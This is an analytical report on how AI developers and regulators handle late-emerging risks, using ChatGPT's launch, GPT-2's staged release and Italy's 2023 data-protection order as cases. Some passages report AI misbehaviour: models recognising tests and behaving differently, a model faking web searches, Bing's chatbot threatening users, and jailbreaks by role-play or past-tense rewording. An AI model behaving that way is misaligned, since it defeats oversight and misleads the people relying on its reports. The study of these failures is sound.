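# Fast Release and Late-Emerging Risk: ChatGPT as a Test of Self-Assessment Before Release and Monitoring After It

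## The timing problem and the two ways of dealing with it

Generative AI products create text, pictures or other material at a user's request, and some have reached a mass audience within weeks of release. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. By mid-2025, more than 700 million people used it every week and sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) put weekly users at close to a billion.

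Products that spread this fast can carry late-emerging risks, which are risks that nobody could see, or nobody did see, until the product was in wide use. A developer can look for these risks by assessing its own product before release, or someone can monitor the product after release and act on what they find. Lawmakers have to decide how much to rely on each approach, a problem that predates AI.

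David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that both halves have the same cause, because a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and embedding it also makes it harder to change.

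*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) applies the dilemma to chatbots and similar products, arguing that they have spread faster than the personal computer or the commercial internet. The dilemma fits ChatGPT only partly, because OpenAI runs it on its own servers and can alter or withdraw a model for everyone at once, which a car maker cannot do with a car. The greater difficulty is that people and businesses have come to depend on the product. Repairs after deployment disrupt their operations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They add that a developer loses control altogether once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it cannot recall them.

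In Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge's advice for dealing with the dilemma was to keep several options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to make decisions that people can later correct. On that view, early knowledge matters less when a release is easy to reverse, because the developer can learn from use.

### The two instruments

*Self-assessment before release* means that the developer itself checks its product against requirements before release, without an outside body deciding whether it passes. Legal writers call this ex-ante self-assessment. *Post-market monitoring* means systematically collecting and analyzing data on how a released product behaves and what harm it does, with a duty to act on the findings. In EU product law, the boundary between the two is "placing on the market", the moment when a product first becomes available in the Union. The AI Act,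 the EU's general law on AI, uses both instruments.

The case for self-assessment rests on knowledge and timing. A developer knows what data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly don't, and an outside examiner would have to learn all this while the technology improves from month to month. Changes are also easiest to make before anyone depends on the product, and only a check before release can protect the first users, since monitoring finds problems after people have started using the product. There is evidence that such checks change what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

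The case for monitoring is that nobody has to guess what people will do. Real users bring questions, habits and troubles in proportions that no test designer knows. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, because use shifts over time, new uses appear and the model works inside a larger system. With mass use, rare faults also occur often enough to be found. Monitoring can also correct the earlier assessment, because a developer that wrote down its expectations before release can compare them with what happened.

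Both assessment before release and monitoring after it can fail because of the people who run them. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, so it has a reason to finish testing early. Monitoring needs an agreed definition of harm, and Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. COMPAS's developer, working from the same data, replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Even when everyone agrees that a product is causing harm, developers have to fix it quickly if it is already in use, which generally rules out retraining the whole model.

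### Why a risk stays hidden until release

The simplest reason a test before release can miss a harm is that the harm is rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. The chance that a test of *n* conversations contains no instance is (1 − 0.00001)^*n*. For 10,000 conversations this is about 0.90, so about nine in ten such tests would miss the harm. For a 95% chance of at least one instance, the developer needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001), or about 300,000, conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the harm happens about 1,000 times a day. That volume is realistic for ChatGPT, since 2.5 billion messages a day would make 100 million conversations even at 25 messages each.

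A test that finds no harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The table shows the chance that tests of different sizes will catch this harm, and the highest rate of harm consistent with finding none, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Conversations in the test | Chance of at least one instance of a 1-in-100,000 harm | Highest rate a clean test leaves open | Cases a day at that rate, with 100 million conversations |
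|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 330,000 | 300 |

All this assumes that whoever reviews the test recognises the harm every time. A reviewer who catches half the instances needs twice as many conversations.

Harmful answers can also be rare among the answers to a single question, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same request differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests, making each request once and then 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single trial and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000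 trials. Most safety tests sample one answer or a few, but the users of a widely used model can together ask the same thing 10,000 times, even if no ordinary user would do so alone.

Other harms depend on how people use the product. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording is a poor guide to how a model will respond to another. Use also changes after release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The rise in messages is the more informative figure, because the count of tasks tried can only go up. Developers could list possible misuses in advance, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al.,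 2026) finds that most organisations do not do so systematically. It also finds that methods for doing so remain immature where a model's abilities depend on its prompts and the tools around it.

Some harm builds up slowly. If it takes three months of daily conversation to develop, it will not appear in a two-week test. Adding testers or conversations makes rare harms easier to find, but it does not help with this problem. Safety tests that grade one reply at a time have a related weakness, because a sequence of replies may be unacceptable even when each reply is acceptable on its own.

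The product itself may change, too. A developer can replace the model behind a chatbot, or rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives, without changing the chatbot's name. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI's own researchers, measured how often the company's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, it found that the rate varied more during the life of one model than between one model and its successor. The researchers caution that changes to the standing instructions confound this comparison, but such changes are also one reason a check made on release day may become unreliable.

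Finally, other companies build on the model. A small number of models now underlie applications in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it. The original developer may never see those applications. Their makers add their own data, instructions and tools, and the combination can fail even if each part passed its tests.

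### The gap between tests and real use

A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Part of the gap comes from poor measurement. Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rely on multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, which inflates the scores. Even a sound score may not carry over to real use. In one study they cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Another, covering more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. No set of tests can anticipate every way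 a model can fail. Researchers have, for example, got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

The study of warm models supports a narrower conclusion than Bengio and colleagues' claim that some harms surface only in deployment. The researchers found the errors by testing. The usual benchmarks missed them, but a developer who knew what to look for could have added the right test. The medical study is better evidence for the claim because it involved real interactions.

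Another difficulty is that models can often tell a test from real use, and may behave differently when tested. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records of its own kind into real conversations and tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions.

Better tests can close some of the gap. Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the real rate. When the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. On a test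 of whether the model recognises an evaluation, the replayed conversations also gave results close to those for real traffic.

The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, a model of early 2026, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their test set-up and the live product, which they may be able to remove. Even then, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The sample also left out traffic from other companies' products, so the method has not yet been tested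 on harm that arises when others build on the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address rarity in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each request in a small test draws out a harmful answer, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among a much larger number of requests. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the requests after release. Of the five reasons for a hidden risk, rarity is the only one under which this assumption still holds.

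### Two legal answers from 2023

Legal scholars faced the same problem in the spring of 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and ChatGPT was a few months old. The draft classified AI systems by the purpose their provider intended, where the provider was the company that put the system on the market under its own name. A system intended for one of the listed sensitive areas counted as high-risk and was subject to strict duties, while most others were not.

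Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that two features of generative AI break this scheme. One is open context, meaning that the provider does not build the system for any particular use and the user decides what it is for. The other is scale, because anyone who can write a sentence can operate it. If the strict duties begin only when somebody uses the system in a sensitive area, they come too late, because flaws in the data or the model have already spread to many applications. If the duties cover every such system because somebody might use it that way, the law over-regulates. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties. Because they thought the risks were impossible to predict, they also wanted providers of very large models to look for and reduce systemic risks regularly. They modelled this duty on the Digital Services Act, the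 EU's law on online platforms, which already places such a duty on services with very many users.

Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, agreed with the diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. They read the draft as covering nearly all large models. A provider could escape the strict duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, and Helberger and Diakopoulos saw this as an easy way out. Hacker and colleagues replied, in effect, that no provider could exclude those uses in good faith, because it would know that somebody would use the model for a high-risk purpose anyway. The provider would then have to analyse the risks of every possible application in every sensitive area, which "seems to border on the impossible". Much of the work would go into uses that never happen, and only the richest companies could afford it.

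They wanted the main duties to fall on the companies that adapt a model for a specific high-risk use and on those that use it for that purpose. They compared models to screws and bolts, which have to meet aerospace standards only when they go into a spaceship. Because a small firm adapting a model knows little about how the developer trained it, they wanted the law to compel developers to cooperate and share information, with protection for trade secrets. Developers would also keep some duties, such as checking the training data for discrimination. They also favoured staged release, which gives access to growing groups of users with a check before each step, and a system in which users report harmful output and reports from registered "trusted flaggers" get priority.

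Which side is right depends on who can see the risk. When a hospital builds a model into its records system, Hacker and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the hospital knows how the model will be used and the developer does not. Their scheme fits ChatGPT itself less well. When somebody asks it for medical advice at home, no company stands between OpenAI and the user, and nobody has declared a high-risk purpose. Only the reporting system and the staged release from their proposal still apply in that situation, and together they come close to the continuous monitoring that Helberger and Diakopoulos asked for.

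### Five facts for comparing cases

Arguments of this kind can go on for a long time when there are no incidents to settle them. Incidents have occurred since 2022, and they can be compared using five facts about each.

Three questions apply to each case. The first is what the developer checked before release. If it never looked for the risk in question, the case is evidence against that assessment, but not much evidence about what a better one could do. The second is what harm appeared, since its nature usually shows which of the five reasons kept it hidden and whether a larger or different test would have helped. The third is who noticed the harm first. Monitoring worked if the developer first found the harm in its own data. If users, journalists or a regulator noticed it before the company did, the risk came to light through wide use, not through monitoring in the strict sense.

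How long did it take to notice the problem and fix it? At 1,000 cases a day, a month's delay means 30,000 more cases. What did the fix cost, and what did it leave undone? A company may be able to withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon, but it can't undo the harm already done to a user or recall a picture already in circulation.

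## The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". According to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022), the company had adapted ChatGPT to conversation from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to steer the model towards answers people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Software developers could already use a closely related model, InstructGPT. The main novelty was a chat window that almost anyone could use.

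### What OpenAI had checked

OpenAI named no specific safety tests in the launch post. It credited human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but gave no figures. In March 2023, members of the team told MIT Technology Review that staff and outside groups had tried to get unwanted answers from the model before release, and that some trusted users had tried it early. The unwanted answers they found were of kinds that GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, also produced, so the team judged the risk acceptable for a research preview. Comparing a new model with an old one in this way is sensible, but it doesn't account for how many people would use the new product, or for what.

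OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT could write plausible but false answers, change its answer when a user slightly reworded the question, show bias and follow harmful instructions. The company said the false answers were hard to fix because the training process had no source of truth to check answers against, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

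OpenAI relied on its users to find other faults. It hoped for feedback "on issues that we are not already aware of", particularly harmful answers that came up in ordinary use, and entrants in a feedback contest could win up to $500 in credits. This was a limited form of monitoring, since it depended on volunteers recognising a harm and reporting it.

### How fast use grew

OpenAI did not expect a mass audience. According to an Atlantic account quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

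The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023, is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported that UBS cited data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, and put daily visitors in January at about 13 million, more than double the December level. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 57 million users at the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), an American think tank. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, cited a figure of 123 million monthly users from a UBS note of the same week. The growth was extraordinary, but the 100 million figure is only approximate. OpenAI announced its own figure of 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

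The gap between expected and actual use matters for rare harms. Suppose again that a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and each user has one conversation. With 100,000 users in the first week, OpenAI could expect one case that week. With 13 million visitors a day, it could expect 130 cases a day.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-2, far more slowly. The model, announced in February 2019, could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

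In May 2019 OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for publishing larger and larger versions of a model, with time after each one to study its effects. Hacker and colleagues later proposed a different kind of staging, in which the model stays the same and the group of users grows. Because OpenAI published the weights at each step, it could not undo any of them. The table gives the size of each version in parameters, essentially a count of its weights.

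| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that point |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It feared fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | It thought the risk of misuse much lower than for the full model, and many others could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles; more than five groups had replicated the model |
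| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version; there was no strong evidence of misuse |

Outside partners produced much of this evidence. Cornell University ran the credibility surveys, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI studied whether software could recognise the model's text, and in August it estimated that a usable detector would need to be accurate at least 99.9% of the time, while existing ones were accurate about 90 to 95% of the time.

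It is harder to say what the nine months achieved. The August survey made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models, while the small rise in credibility by November made it more willing to release the full one. Other developers had published larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI could see little of what they did with it. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the caution worked, that it was unnecessary, or that nobody saw the misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that when OpenAI first withheld the model, some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

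### OpenAI's case for learning from release

"Iterative deployment" is OpenAI's name for releasing early and often in order to learn from real use. The best evidence for this approach is in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT, in which OpenAI describes correcting a mistaken pre-release assessment after seeing how people used GPT-3. The company had expected people to use the model for political disinformation. Past campaigns had involved long misleading texts, so it capped the length of the model's output. It later stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. A pilot study then found that the length limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short messages might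 be the greater danger.

However, that experience came from careful releases. GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private trials, and OpenAI reviewed what customers were building and limited how much they could generate. Its stated aim was to learn at small scale before going further, but it released ChatGPT straight to the general public. OpenAI could fairly cite the staged releases of related models as evidence of ChatGPT's abilities. But those releases could not show what millions of students would do with it, because their users were software developers with approved projects.

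In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI argued that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adapt while the stakes are low. It said it would change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, for instance if releases accelerated an unsafe race. It also wanted developers like itself to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led the company's work on controlling future AI, resigned and accused it of neglecting safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook" and that experience could help show the way, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

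OpenAI set out the fullest case for deployment in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and that this was why it had shown "outsized caution" over GPT-2. It now expected steady progress, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe, and so argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

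Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). He argued that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder. Brundage was defending his own work, since he had co-written both the GPT-2 announcement and the lessons of 2022. But the record supports him, because OpenAI released a version, gathered evidence and then decided on the next.

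In 2026 OpenAI moved back towards caution. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) treated the limits of testing as a reason to start with limited, closely monitored access and be ready to pause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was extending its tests of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

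By September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, was calling for mandatory national safety rules and independent assessment. He wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should document their safeguards before continuing any major frontier training run. OpenAI still believes that use reveals what tests miss, but it now wants more evidence before it widens access, and sometimes before it trains a model at all. This is closer to its practice in 2019 than in November 2022.

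### Consent and irreversible harm

If a company releases a product partly to discover what harm it does, its users are taking part in an experiment. In 2016, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed conditions for such experiments, including that the people exposed should know about the experiment and be able to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body should have approved it.

ChatGPT partly met these conditions. OpenAI told users that the product was a research preview and described its faults, and anyone could stop using it. But no outside body approved the launch, and a warning on a web page does not guarantee that users understand it. People who never used ChatGPT also had no way to withdraw. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned in 2023 that it was describing him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case in which he had been the whistleblower. The objection about consent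 is therefore much stronger for bystanders like Hood than for adults who had read the warning.

Other critics object to the method itself where the harm could be irreversible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, made this objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argued that if there is a decent chance that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait until developers know how to prevent that. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that where abilities grow exponentially, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

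OpenAI and these critics disagree about whether small harms will give warning of large ones. With invented facts or spam, small harms usually do give warning, and the developer can adjust. Events after ChatGPT's launch don't show whether the same is true of extreme risks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that some future models might be too dangerous for general release, and that it might test them in controlled settings or limit them to trusted users.

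### Whether the launch made rivals hurry

Critics also feared that each release would push competitors to be less careful. The clearest case is Google, which had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared but withheld it from general release. CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because mistakes would damage its reputation. The same month, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT.

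Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and after Reuters pointed out the error, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March, through a waiting list. Bloomberg later reported that employees testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of the team reviewing AI risks had overruled colleagues who thought it was not ready. She replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their evaluation and added risks to it. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Even given these replies, the change of pace after ChatGPT is hard to explain without competition.

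The evidence on Microsoft is more mixed. On 7 February, it announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing that used a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." But Microsoft had started on the product before ChatGPT came out. A week before ChatGPT's launch, a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a test version. After the wider release, testers reported threats and declarations of love from the chatbot, mostly in long conversations. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with Bing for entertainment, and on 17 February, ten days after the announcement, it limited conversations to five turns. Competition may have made Microsoft less inclined to heed the early warning from its small trial, but the forum complaint cannot show that.

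OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-4, for more than six months of safety work before releasing it in March 2023. It asked forecasters how the release would affect competition, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure on rivals. OpenAI did not wait the additional six months, and it published the forecast when it released the model.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, described an "out-of-control race". They also cited OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come. No major developer paused. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail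 about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

Reports of hurried testing continued. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but that it "didn't cut corners". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to test new OpenAI models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on known risks, but it helps less with unknown ones. A tester of GPT-4 told the Financial Times, for example, that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into testing.

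OpenAI has since accepted part of the critics' view. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Altman told staff in September 2026 that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. In November the company argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, and that its own pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

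### What surfaced in the first months

ChatGPT's false answers caused trouble almost at once. On 5 December 2022 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned text from ChatGPT because too many of its answers looked right but were wrong. In March 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them told the judge he had not known its content could be false, although OpenAI had listed that limitation first in its launch post. OpenAI knew ChatGPT could give false answers but had not foreseen how readily people would rely on them.

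OpenAI had also warned that the safeguards would sometimes fail. Within about a day, users were sharing ways around them, typically by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or role-play. By January, Fortune (2023) was reporting evidence of racial bias, another fault OpenAI had listed.

Cheating is a less straightforward case. The launch post did not mention schools, but OpenAI's researchers had listed fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses of GPT-3 in their 2020 paper on the model. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in early January 2023, and at the end of that month OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text. The tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, in a batch of 100 essays, 20 of them by ChatGPT, it would catch about five of the 20 and wrongly flag about seven written by students.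 OpenAI withdrew the tool in July. The company had good reason to expect, from the GPT-2 studies, that detection would be difficult.

A fault in ordinary software caused the data leak of 20 March 2023. The leak let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI had not foreseen the fault, and tests of the model's answers could not have found it. Within days, the leak contributed to an order from Italy's data protection authority.

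### The five facts

| Fact | ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|
| Checks before release | Staff, outside groups and trusted users looked for bad answers. OpenAI compared what they found with earlier models and did not plan for a mass audience. |
| Harm | People relied on false answers and invented sources, got round the safeguards and cheated at school. A software fault exposed private data. |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI knew before launch about false answers, bias and weak safeguards. Users, website moderators and schools first saw the practical consequences. |
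| Time to notice and remedy | Users noticed false answers and weak safeguards within days, and schools reacted to cheating within about five weeks. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on the day of the leak, but its updates only reduced the other problems. |
| Cost and what remained | OpenAI could update the model without recalling anything. It found no reliable way to detect AI-written essays, and could not undo the harm to people such as Hood. |

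## Italy's order to stop ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the data leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

The GDPR leaves the first check to the company. Before using personal data, a company must determine which of six legal grounds allows the use, be able to prove that it did so, and inform the people concerned. If the use is likely to carry a high risk, the company must also write a data protection impact assessment beforehand. Normally no authority has to approve any of this, but an authority can examine it after release and restrict or ban the processing, even if the company skipped the earlier checks.

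### The leak and the emergency order

The leak was small. According to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a user alerted OpenAI almost seven hours after the leak began. A previously unknown bug in an open-source software library had sent some messages and answers to the wrong users. OpenAI corrected the code the same day, added checks and used its logs to work out whose data the bug might have exposed. For subscribers, this data included names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. The leak potentially affected 440 people in Italy.

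A company has 72 hours to report such a leak to the competent authority. OpenAI reported it in time, but to the Irish authority, because it was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland and assumed that the authority there would tell the others. The Garante learned of the leak from the press. In its view, OpenAI had to notify the authority of every member state with affected users, because the subsidiary did not exist yet.

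It then looked at the whole product and gave four grounds for its order, none of which concerned the bug:

- OpenAI had not properly informed users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with their data.
- It had no legal ground for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT made false statements about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
- Nothing checked the age of users, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

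All four faults had existed since ChatGPT's launch 120 days earlier. Anyone who signed up could have noticed the missing age check, but the Garante opened its investigation only after an unrelated software bug was reported in the news.

The Garante imposed an immediate, temporary limit on data processing and gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. This was not an order to switch ChatGPT off, but it had the same effect because OpenAI could not run the service for people in Italy without processing their data.

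Carlo Blengino criticised the order in a message of 2 April, which Benedetto (2023) quoted on a discussion list. He objected that the Garante's president had signed it alone, supposedly because the matter was too urgent for the board to meet, and that the order did not explain the urgency. The board ratified the order on 8 April, which dealt with the first objection. The second was harder to answer, because OpenAI had fixed the leak ten days before the order and the remaining faults were four months old.

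In its 2024 decision, the Garante explained why it considered the violations serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data might include anyone in the country with information on the public web. The Garante added that the violations had lasted only four months because the emergency order had ended them. These are good reasons for acting, and the closest the Garante came to justifying an immediate order, but they don't explain why it could not first have set OpenAI a short deadline and left the service running.

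### The conditions and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI offered to talk on 3 April and met the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April, the regulator's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. The limit on processing would lapse once OpenAI had met the first seven. The table groups the nine conditions by subject.

| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
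|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of personal data in training, to users and non-users, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a new notice and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training | 30 April | Put forms online |
| Correct false data about people, or erase the data if correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email, and said it was still researching correction |
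| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", a ground that does not require consent |
| Ask users their age and turn away those too young | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| Plan a real age check | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
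| Run a public information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the Garante let ChatGPT return. The new form for refusing the use of data in training was open to people across the EU, not only in Italy, according to *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI later confirmed that non-users had no way to opt out before the Garante intervened.

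The age checks were weaker. In April a child could still get in by typing a false date of birth. Yoti's later methods included estimating age from a selfie. OpenAI put the error at 1.79 years, which is too large to tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old reliably. OpenAI introduced the Yoti system only for users in Italy.

The order of events suggests that the block gave the Garante much of its influence. OpenAI dealt with seven conditions in 17 days while the service was down. The Garante later found that OpenAI had disobeyed only one condition, the information campaign, which fell due after ChatGPT had returned. But OpenAI also kept to the timetable for the age checks after the service returned, and it said that it had no marketing department at the time and had misunderstood what campaign the Garante wanted. A deadline backed by the threat of a block might have worked as well as the block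 itself.

### What the block cost

The immediate harm fell on ChatGPT's users in Italy, who had done nothing wrong. Economists treated the block as a natural experiment because OpenAI cut off Italy but kept the service running in neighbouring countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers' output and their use of tools to bypass the block, while other researchers studied the share prices of Italian firms exposed to the technology.

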